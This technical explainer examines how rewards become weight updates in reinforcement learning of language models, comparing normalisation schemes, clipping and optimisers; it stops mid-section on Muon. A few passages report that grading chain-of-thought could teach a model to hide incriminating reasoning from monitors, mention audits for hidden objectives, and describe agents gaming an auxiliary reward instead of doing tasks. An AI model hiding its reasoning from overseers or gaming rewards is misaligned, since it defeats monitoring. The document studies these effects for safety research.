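# Comparing how strongly reward changes separately trained AI systems

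## From a reward to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure gives each of an AI system's outputs a number, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers of large language models use this method to train their models to follow instructions, solve mathematical problems and write software.

The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Any lasting effect of a reward is a change in these numbers, and anyone with copies of the weights from before and after training can measure its size. Comparing that measurement with one from another system is harder. Two separately trained systems can differ in size, in the scale of their rewards, in the rule that converts rewards into weight changes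 and in the number format that stores the weights. Any of these differences can change the measurement without changing the effect of training on behaviour.

### The chain from reward to output

A model in training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop for language models. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) updates the policy based on those scores.

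To turn a reward into a weight update, the training program first subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the output did than usual. The program then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate of change for each weight that would make the sampled output more probable, and multiplies it by the advantage. The optimiser converts the product into a step, which the program adds to the weights, and the computer stores the result in a format of limited precision. The updated model then assigns different probabilities to outputs for the same prompt.

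The central part of this chain is the policy-gradient formula, which Lambert derives in general form. For a language model it can be written like this:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_k \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid s_k)\Big]$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights, J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns, and ∇ marks a gradient with respect to the weights, so the left-hand side is the gradient of average reward. On the right, y is an answer that the policy generates with its current weights, and 𝔼 is an average over such answers. An answer consists of n tokens, each a word or fragment of a word. The k-th token is y<sub>k</sub>, and s<sub>k</sub> is all the text before it, including the prompt. π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>k</sub> | s<sub>k</sub>) is the probability the policy gave to that token, and the gradient of its logarithm points in the direction that makes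 the token more probable. The weights move in that direction if the advantage, A<sub>k</sub>, is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

The logarithm lets a training program estimate the gradient of an average from a few hundred generated answers, without enumerating every possible text. This works because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average can itself be written as an average over samples.

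Plain gradient ascent, the simplest optimiser, multiplies the gradient estimate by a learning rate α and adds the result to the weights. Lambert traces this back to REINFORCE, an early algorithm whose update is Δθ = α(r − b)e, where r is the reward, b the baseline and e the gradient of the log-probability. The size of the update therefore depends on the learning rate and that gradient as much as on the reward.

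The whole chain can be worked through in numbers for a policy with only two actions. Its two weights are logits, one for each action. A softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The program samples the first action, which earns a reward of 1. With no baseline, the advantage is also 1.

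The lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) contain the derivation of the softmax gradient. For the chosen action's logit it is 1 minus that action's probability, and for any other logit it is minus the other action's probability. The gradient here is therefore (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 gives a step of (0.05, −0.05), and the logits, which began at zero, now equal the step. The first action's new probability is

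$$\frac{e^{0.05}}{e^{0.05} + e^{-0.05}} \approx 0.525$$

The size of the step can be measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which here is √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071. A single reward of 1 has therefore moved the weights by about 0.071 and raised the probability from 0.500 to 0.525.

If the program now samples the same action and gives the same reward, the gradient is (0.475, −0.475), the step has norm 0.067 and the probability rises to 0.549. The second step is smaller because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more probable, so equal rewards can produce unequal updates even within one system.

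### Reward as a multiplier

In the worked example, the reward appears once, as a factor in a multiplication after the action, and is never an input to the policy. Two writers on AI alignment have built an argument on this fact. Ringer, in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, objects to the familiar comparison of a model to a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. In basic reinforcement learning, the model acts, a reward function rates the actions, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make the better-rated actions more likely. Ringer instead compares training to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and, without giving any of them a biscuit, breeds only from those that sit.

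Alex Turner (TurnTrout) made the same point at greater length in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, and proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting update strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which Turner argues probably concern rubbish and bins and have little to do with the button. Turner restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a model of the environment to plan.

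Commenters on Ringer's post pointed out that many training methods add a value function, a learned predictor of future reward that supplies the baseline and is itself trained on the rewards. Ringer replied that the policy network still has no access to reward when it acts. But another commenter noted that the policy and the value function often share weights, so the predictor's gradients alter the policy's network too. A measured change in the shared weights therefore combines the effect of making well-rated actions more probable with the effect of correcting the reward prediction. Another reader found the breeding analogy misleading, since gradient descent usually improves a single network rather than choosing among many.

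Changing the reward can change behaviour without changing any weights when a planner uses reward directly or a model takes it as input. The writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of algorithms, a dispute behind the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. For example, a game-playing program that searches ahead can reach finished games and score them by their true result, so that reward directly guides its choice of move. Turner's answer depends on how much the program relies on search. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would optimise reward, but does not expect the same of a search that relies on a neural network's learned estimates. Ringer also accepts that reward can be the target for decision transformers, models that take a desired reward as part of their input.

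Turner has since withdrawn one argument. In a later reassessment, he accepts that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it. What a trained model comes to pursue remains an open question, but under policy-gradient training, reward still changes a language model's weights by scaling an update.

### Step, path length and displacement

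Training applies the optimiser thousands of times, and three quantities describe how far the weights move. A step is the change in the weights from one application. The path length is the sum of the norms of all the steps. The displacement is the final weights minus the initial weights, and its size is its norm.

Path length can be much larger than displacement and is never smaller. The two are equal only when every step points the same way. After its first step, the two-action policy has logits (0.05, −0.05). If the program now samples the second action, which also earns 1, the new step is about (−0.0525, 0.0525), with norm 0.074. The path length is then 0.071 + 0.074 = 0.145. But the weights are almost back where they started, so the displacement has norm 0.0035, about one-fortieth of the path length, and the first action's probability is 0.499. Either figure could truthfully be reported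 as "how much reward changed this policy".

Researchers who compare finished models usually report displacement, because it needs only two saved copies of the weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports it for a four-billion-parameter language model trained in two ways. One was GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The other was evolution strategies, which computes no gradient. It makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well. After training on an arithmetic puzzle, the displacement was 1.00 under GRPO and 87.28 under evolution strategies. In the paper's single-task comparison, the two methods reached almost the same accuracy on the puzzle, 74.5% and 75.1% respectively.

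### Who compares update sizes, and why

One reason to compare these changes is to predict forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes forgetting under evolution strategies to large, dense updates, which moved the weights 1,000 times as far as GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. After training on four tasks in sequence, their evolution-strategies model's weights had moved 94 times as far as the GRPO model's. The evolution-strategies model lost 3.7 points on a general-knowledge test, while the GRPO model gained 0.8, but it gained 2.2 points on an instruction-following test, while the GRPO model lost 1.3.

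In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and recorded how much it forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities had moved, explained 96% in this toy problem and 71% in their language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relation between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. This evidence suggests that weight change predicts forgetting poorly and that output change predicts it better, though how strongly is uncertain.

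A second use is to judge how much pressure one objective put on a model. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some of its training runs had mistakenly let graders read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model trained this way might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how useful the reasoning is for monitoring, but expects that enough pressure would cause one.

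In its review of OpenAI's post, the safety group Redwood Research tried to bound the pressure. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for the model GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the reasoning changed the score in one in a thousand of those, it did so in 15 of every million trajectories overall (the review gives 150, which misplaces a decimal point). The review also proposes that if the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth of the reward's standard deviation, training on N trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories in which the reasoning accounts for the whole standard deviation. With plain policy gradients and small learning rates, this follows from the formula, because the advantage is a simple multiplier. The bound did not settle the matter, because OpenAI has not disclosed the total amount of training, and even a tiny fraction of it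 may exceed the amounts in most published experiments.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The share of episodes doesn't account for how much the reasoning altered each reward or how far each reward moved the weights, so we can't conclude from it that the pressure on that model was five times the pressure on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

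Auditors have a third use for such measurements. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe alignment audits as investigations into whether a model has undesired objectives, and they deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective as a test case. An auditor who has checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after each training stage could use the size of the change to decide which stage to examine first, provided that a larger measured change means a larger effect.

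### Three tests for a comparable measure

A measure used to compare systems should have the same unit in each. The 0.071 in the worked example is a distance between pairs of logits, while the 1.00 that Hoy and colleagues found for GRPO is a distance across a network's roughly four billion weights, so the ratio of the two is meaningless.

The measure should also stay the same when someone rewrites a network without changing its behaviour. Suppose the two-action policy stores each logit as a tenth of its value and multiplies by ten before the softmax. The shift in probability from 0.500 to 0.525 then corresponds to a weight change of norm 0.0071 instead of 0.071. The slides on gradient bandits give a more extreme case, in which adding 1,000 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For the two-action policy, that change has a norm of about 1,414, which is 20,000 times the norm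 of the 0.071 step that did alter the policy. A comparison of output probabilities meets this requirement automatically.

Finally, readers need to know what value the measure takes for a meaningless change, so that they can tell a large number from an ordinary one. In the evolution-strategies experiment, Hoy and colleagues argue that most directions in weight space don't affect performance on the task, and that the method only performs a random walk along them. The squared displacement should then grow as α²dT/N, where d is the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of noisy copies per step. With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30) and d of about four billion, the formula gives a displacement of about 87, and they measured 87.28. For all four tasks together it gives 173, and they measured 173.00. Noise alone would have produced almost all of this distance, so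 the 87-to-1 ratio between the two methods is not evidence that reward changed one model more strongly than the other.

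## How the size of a reward enters the gradient, and where it cancels

In the policy-gradient formula, multiplying the advantage by ten multiplies the gradient by ten. But training programs compute the advantage from the reward in different ways, and some remove the reward's scale, so a reward of 10 does not necessarily change a model more than a reward of 1.

Suppose a program samples four answers to each of two prompts. One answer to each prompt earns a reward, 1 for the first prompt and 10 for the second, and the other three earn 0. The table shows the number that multiplies the gradient of the rewarded answer under four common methods.

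| Method | Rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) | Rewards (10, 0, 0, 0) | Effect of multiplying every reward in the batch by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the raw reward | 1 | 10 | Tenfold |
| Subtract the group's mean | 0.75 | 7.5 | Tenfold |
| Subtract the mean, then divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.73 | None |
| Subtract the mean, then divide by one scale for the whole batch | 0.24 | 2.44 | None |

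Subtracting the mean removes any constant that all the rewards share, so rewards of (101, 100, 100, 100) give the same advantages as (1, 0, 0, 0), but it doesn't change the scale. Some programs instead subtract the mean reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers in the group. With four answers, an advantage of 0.75 becomes 1, so this difference alone makes one system's gradients a third larger than another's.

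Dividing every advantage by one number computed from the whole batch cancels a factor that all the groups share but keeps the differences between groups. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about very large photographs, uses the root mean square of all the advantages in the batch. This division changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.

Developers have not settled on one method. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three options on mathematics problems: dividing by each group's standard deviation, using one global scale, and not dividing. Dividing by the group's standard deviation worked best for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the three were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion.

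### Why GRPO ignores reward scale

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is what GRPO does. For an answer with reward R<sub>i</sub>, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant. For rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so the advantages are 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 for the rewarded answer and −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each of the others. For (10, 0, 0, 0), μ is 2.5 and σ is 4.33, and the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58.

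The general proof, which appears in *MO-GRPO* (2025) among other places, takes one line. Replace each reward R<sub>i</sub> with aR<sub>i</sub> + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so, leaving ε aside,

$$\frac{(aR_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*SetGRPO* (2026) reports that rescaling and shifting the rewards caused no systematic change in the updates when tested on stored answers with the policy held fixed. The cancellation can also remove scaling that a developer wants. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) wanted to multiply the rewards on harder prompts to concentrate training on them. GRPO's division would have cancelled the multiplier, so for pass/fail rewards they apply it after the division.

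The constant ε, one millionth in their program, prevents division by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. R<sub>i</sub> − μ and σ are then both zero, so the advantage is 0 and the group contributes no gradient. The constant also limits the invariance when σ is very small. Rewards of (0.001, 0, 0, 0) still give the rewarded answer an advantage of 1.73, but with (0.000001, 0, 0, 0), ε is larger than σ and the advantage falls to 0.52.

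Two GRPO implementations can compute different advantages from the same rewards because there are two usual definitions of the standard deviation. One divides the sum of squared deviations by G, the other by G − 1. Lin and colleagues note that using G − 1 instead of G multiplies each advantage by √((G − 1)/G), which turns 1.73 into 1.5 for four answers.

The invariance also does not hold when a reward has several parts and only one of them is rescaled. Suppose one answer earns 1 for correctness and 0 for style, and a second earns 0 for correctness and 0.5 for style. The correct answer has the higher total. If the developer multiplies the style score by four, the totals become 1 and 2, and GRPO favours the second answer. *MO-GRPO* avoids this by standardising each part separately before adding them.

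An unusually large reward has a limited effect on the answer that earned it but a large effect on the other answers in its group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), however large the reward. For four answers, that limit is about 1.73. Rewards of (1000, 1, 0, 0) give advantages of about 1.732, −0.576, −0.578 and −0.578. Because of the 1000, the answer that earned 1 becomes less probable almost as fast as the answers that earned 0.

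### Clipping the ratio and clipping the reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and most versions of GRPO take several steps on the same batch of answers. To stop the policy from moving too far on old data, they track the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the program generated the answer. The objective, as Ge and colleagues write it, is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A\big)$$

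where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is often 0.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) states explicitly that whether clipping applies depends on the ratio and the advantage's sign, so the advantage's size plays no part. Below the threshold, ten times the advantage gives ten times the gradient, so any reward scale that remains in the advantage survives ratio clipping in a single gradient.

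Over several steps, clipping reduces the difference that a larger advantage makes. Suppose the two-action policy from the previous section starts with both probabilities at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. With an advantage of 1, the fifth step on the same sample raises the action's probability to 0.621, past the threshold of 0.6, and clipping then stops further updates from that sample. With an advantage of 10, the first step raises the probability to 0.731, and the updates stop there. An advantage ten times as large therefore moves the weights about twice as far.

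Clipping the reward itself is an older remedy from value-based reinforcement learning, in which a network predicts the future reward of each action and the program picks the action with the highest prediction. The scale of the rewards affects the prediction error, which in turn affects the gradient. In 2016, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues measured the consequences on 57 Atari games in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In Pong no reward exceeds 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600.

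With raw rewards, the games' median gradient norms spanned more than six orders of magnitude, although the algorithm was the same. The paper's analysis of plain gradient descent explains part of this spread. The error grows in proportion to the rewards, and so do the final layer's weights, which multiply the error as it passes back to the lower layers. Doubling the rewards therefore quadruples the updates to those layers.

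The usual practice was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which still left gradient norms spread over almost four orders of magnitude. Clipping also changed what the agents learned, because in Ms. Pac-Man a ghost became worth the same as a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which trains the network on targets rescaled by a running mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the final layer to keep the network's predictions the same when the scale changes. This narrowed the spread to less than two orders of magnitude, with norms roughly between 1 and 20, and the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts.

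### Success rate takes the place of reward size

Once GRPO has removed the reward's scale, the strength of an update depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a share p of the group's answers pass. Then σ is √(p(1 − p)), each passing answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each failing answer has −√(p/(1 − p)). The mean absolute advantage is

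$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This equals 1 when half the answers pass, 0.87 in the example where one in four passes, and 0.44 when one in twenty passes. By contrast, Lin and colleagues prove that the root mean square of the advantages is 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal, so a training log that records only the root mean square would not show the effect of success rate.

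The dependence carries over to the gradient. Bay and Yearick prove that with pass/fail rewards the GRPO gradient from one prompt, before any clipping, is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where s̄<sub>+</sub> is the average gradient of the log-probability over the passing answers and s̄<sub>−</sub> is the same average over the failing ones. They describe σ as the size of the update. That is literally true only when the difference in brackets has length 1, as it does in the one-weight policies they simulate. In a language model the difference is a vector with an entry for every weight, and its length can vary from prompt to prompt and from model to model.

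If a program subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by σ, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the factor is σ² instead of σ. σ is 2.3 times as large for a prompt that the model solves half the time as for one that it solves one time in twenty, and σ² is 5.3 times as large. Dropping the division makes the gradient depend on the reward's scale again and shifts training effort away from very hard and very easy problems.

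Groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails are common, and they contribute nothing to the gradient. If a model's true success rate on a problem is p, a group of G answers has probability p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup> of being such a group. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates measured from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. In groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no gradient, and even in groups of 64, 17% would give none. The DAPO method discards these groups and samples replacements, so one DAPO step can contain far more signal than a GRPO step with the same nominal batch size.

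Two models can therefore receive very different updates from the same problem, rewards and code. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight are unanimous for a model that solves the problem half the time, compared with 66% for a model that solves it one time in twenty. Averaged over all groups, including the unanimous ones, σ is about 0.46 for the stronger model and 0.12 for the weaker. The gap also changes during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of unanimous groups rose as the policies mastered their prompts.

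Some developers deliberately alter this dependence. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>, which weakens updates on problems that the model already mostly solves. With γ = 1, the advantage of 1.73 in the four-answer example becomes 1.30.

### How a tiny reward becomes a large one

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify the effect of a reward that its designer meant to be negligible. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 and a pleasing format earns 0.01. In a group with rewards of (10, 0.01, 0, 0), the format reward makes the second answer's advantage 0.0023 higher than the third's. If every answer is wrong, the rewards might be (0.01, 0, 0, 0), which gives the first answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The difference due to format is then 2.31, a thousand times as large.

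The same thing happens when every answer succeeds. Lin and colleagues consider twelve correct answers, one of which receives a small penalty for using a zoom tool once more than the others. Its advantage is −3.32 however small the penalty, provided that ε is negligible. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right has an advantage of only −1, so GRPO penalises the extra zoom more than the error.

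Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment where success earned 10 and failure 0. Agents also received a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for this prediction reward. The advantages reached about ±7 to ±9 in all three runs, with no trend as the coefficient changed, and the agents' success rate fell to 1% or less. They had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of completing the tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

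Those advantages are far above 1.73, the limit for a group of four, because Wang's program computed the mean and standard deviation over every step of the four attempts. That gave up to 200 samples, for which the limit is about 14. The coefficient cancels only while either the prediction reward or the penalty for invalid actions dominates the standard deviation, and the two were similar in size. But agents trained with the penalty alone did not collapse, which suggests that the prediction reward caused the collapse.

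This weakens Redwood Research's argument that the pressure on a model's reasoning shrinks in proportion to the reasoning's share of the reward's standard deviation. The argument fails when rewards are divided by each group's standard deviation and the answers in a group tie on everything except the reasoning, because the reasoning's small contribution then determines the whole advantage. Setting a sound bound on the pressure would require knowing how often such ties occurred.

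### Similar advantages, different gradients

Standardised advantages have a common scale, but the gradients they multiply do not. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters within a single model. They used GRPO to train the open models Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). One set of runs mixed programming problems, Countdown arithmetic puzzles, competition mathematics (MATH) and questions about financial tables (FinQA). The other mixed three mathematics datasets, listed here from hardest to easiest: DeepScaleR, MATH and basic arithmetic. Each task was equally likely to supply a training prompt.

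The squared norm of a gradient estimated from a batch is, on average, the true squared norm plus a noise term that grows as the batch shrinks. Wu and colleagues removed this bias by splitting each batch in half and taking the inner product of the two halves' gradients, whose noise is independent. To save computation, they measured only the model's last attention block, so their figures are a proxy for the whole network.

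In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH. For basic arithmetic, it was up to 33 times that for the other mathematics tasks, so the norm itself was up to about 5.7 times as large.

These differences in gradient size did not match how much the model was learning on each task. The learning gain at a given step was defined as the average reward over the following steps minus the average over the preceding ones. Programming had the largest gradients in its group of four tasks but among the smallest gains. Arithmetic had the largest gradients in its group of three tasks throughout training, but the smallest gains after the first half.

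The researchers then tested whether gradient size was a useful guide to which tasks to train on more. They sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, but gave every task at least a 10% chance of being sampled. Average test accuracy was lower than with equal sampling in five of six comparisons and higher in one. The largest fall was from 69.67% to 66.00%, for the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but two of the falls were half a percentage point or less. The researchers conclude that gradient size is an unreliable sign of learning gains, but not that favouring tasks with large gradients always does harm.

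Advantages did not explain the imbalance either. Within a task, the gradient norm tended to rise with the mean absolute advantage. This relation disappeared across tasks, and FinQA gave much larger gradients than MATH at the same absolute advantage. The gradient of the log-probability can also differ in size between tasks. Prompt length did not explain the imbalance, since FinQA had the longest prompts and arithmetic the shortest, yet both had large gradients. Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks but could not identify those differences.

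A gradient norm can track progress on one task without being comparable across several. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the squared gradient norm divided by the remaining room for improvement lies between two constants that depend on the curvature of the task's objective. A falling norm can therefore indicate that a model is approaching its best performance on one task, but the same norm on another task may correspond to a very different distance from the best.

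If gradient norms don't reflect how much one model learns on different tasks, under one reward rule and one training program, then a difference in gradient norm between two separately trained models is weak evidence of which learned more. The model with the larger gradient norm may not even have taken larger steps, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Adam does not remove an imbalance between tasks in a mixed batch, because it rescales the combined gradient and leaves each task's share unchanged.

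## How the optimiser sets the size of a step

SGD (stochastic gradient descent), AdamW and Muon turn gradients into steps by different rules, so a learning rate of 0.001 produces a different step under each. If every gradient in a run becomes ten times as large, SGD's steps also become ten times as large, while those of AdamW and Muon hardly change.

Optimiser formulas usually subtract the gradient because they minimise a loss. In policy-gradient training, the loss is the negative of the reward objective, so the gradient g in these formulas is the negative of the policy gradient and has the same size.

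### SGD passes the gradient's size on

SGD is the plain gradient rule of the two-action example, written for a loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

The norm of the step is α‖g<sub>t</sub>‖, the learning rate times the norm of the gradient. In that example, a reward of 1 gave a step of norm 0.071, and a reward of 10 would give 0.71. Anything that changes the gradient's norm, such as the reward scale or the model's success rate, changes the step's norm in the same proportion.

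A common variant of SGD adds momentum, which *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) writes as a running sum, m<sub>t</sub> = μm<sub>t−1</sub> + g<sub>t</sub>, that replaces the gradient in the formula. With μ = 0.9, the sum grows to 10 times the gradient if the gradient stays constant, but only to about 2.3 times its typical size if successive gradients are independent noise. Two SGD runs with the same learning rate of 0.1 can therefore take steps that differ tenfold in size if only one uses momentum.

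### AdamW moves every weight by a similar amount

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

AdamW, the version that most language-model developers use, then computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right)$$

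The hats show that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero. β<sub>1</sub> is usually 0.9 and β<sub>2</sub> is often 0.95 or 0.999. The tiny constant ε, usually 10<sup>−8</sup> here, prevents division by zero, as in GRPO's formula. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly whatever the reward. With λ = 0.01 and a weight of 0.01, it adds 0.0001 to a bracket whose first term is typically about 0.2, so it barely affects the size of a single step.

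On the first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value. Their ratio is 1 or −1, so each weight moves by the learning rate, α. With α = 0.1, the two-action policy's first step is (0.1, −0.1), whether the reward is 1 or 10.

Later steps are smaller, because positive and negative gradients cancel in m while their squares accumulate in v. 苏剑林 (2025), in *Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?*, worked out by how much. Suppose each weight's gradients are independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Then v settles near σ², and m, as a weighted average of noise, has variance σ²(1 − β<sub>1</sub>)/(1 + β<sub>1</sub>). The root mean square (RMS) of the ratio, which is its typical size across the weights, is therefore about

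$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.229$$

A simulation with random numbers gave 0.225, and training runs on models of different sizes gave 0.2 to 0.3. *Asymptotic Estimation of Weight RMS for AdamW* (kexue.fm) credits an earlier paper, *Rotational Equilibrium*, with the same estimate.

The norm of a step equals its RMS times the square root of the number of weights, d. AdamW's step norm is therefore about αc√d. For a model with 8 billion weights, a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> and c = 0.2, it is

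$$10^{-6} \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{8\times10^{9}} \approx 0.018$$

The learning rate and the number of weights are enough to estimate the step norm, without the reward, the gradient or any training examples.

The gradient has some influence through c, which rises when successive gradients are more consistent. If s is the gradient's squared mean divided by its variance, 苏剑林's general formula with β<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 is c ≈ √((s + 0.053)/(s + 1)). So c is about 0.23 for pure noise and 0.37 for s = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as the gradients become identical. A reward that pushes the weights consistently in one direction can therefore produce steps about four times as large as one that produces only noise.

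Reinforcement learning seems to lie near the noisy end. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was −0.007 in a reinforcement learning run and 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. By the formula, c should be close to 0.23 in the first run and higher in the second, though a few weights with very large gradients can largely determine the cosine. The same learning rate may therefore give larger steps in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning.

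### Why Adam cancels the scale of the gradient

Suppose a developer multiplies every gradient by a positive constant k, from the first step onwards. Then m becomes km, v becomes k²v and √v becomes k√v, so the ratio in Adam's formula becomes

$$\frac{k\,\hat m}{k\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon} = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon/k}$$

If ε is zero, multiplying the gradients by k leaves the first step unchanged. The weights after that step are then also unchanged, so the next gradient is again k times what it would have been, and every later step is unchanged for the same reason. If ε is not zero, doing so has the same effect as dividing ε by k.

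Scaling the rewards scales the whole gradient only if reward is the only term in the objective. Many training programs add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the developer multiplies the rewards by ten but does not change the penalty, the balance between the two changes, and so does the direction of the step.

The constant ε matters when √v is not much larger than 10<sup>−8</sup>, which can happen in reinforcement learning. At step 50 of a GRPO run on programming problems, Mukherjee and colleagues divided AdamW's learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> by the denominator in its formula for each weight. Most of the results lay between 1 and 10, so most denominators were between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup>. Some results reached 100, meaning a denominator of about 10<sup>−8</sup>, nearly all of it ε. Dividing every gradient by ten would shrink the step by 45% for a weight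 with √v = 10<sup>−7</sup>, but by only about 1% for one with √v = 10<sup>−5</sup>.

The cancellation also requires the factor to stay the same at every step, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) states. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and then becomes 10 because the reward scale changes. With β<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and β<sub>2</sub> = 0.999, m adapts within tens of steps, but v takes thousands. The weight's step rises from α to about 5.2α after 17 steps and is still about 1.25α after 1,000. Changing the reward scale during training can therefore enlarge AdamW's steps for a long time, although using the same scale from the start would have had no effect.

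### Muon fixes the size of each matrix's step

AdamW treats each weight separately, while Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and the factors by which it stretches them are its singular values. Muon accumulates gradients in a momentum matrix, keeps that matrix's directions and sets all its singular values to roughly 1:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t \qquad M_t = U\Sigma V^{\top} \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \alpha\, UV^{\top}$$

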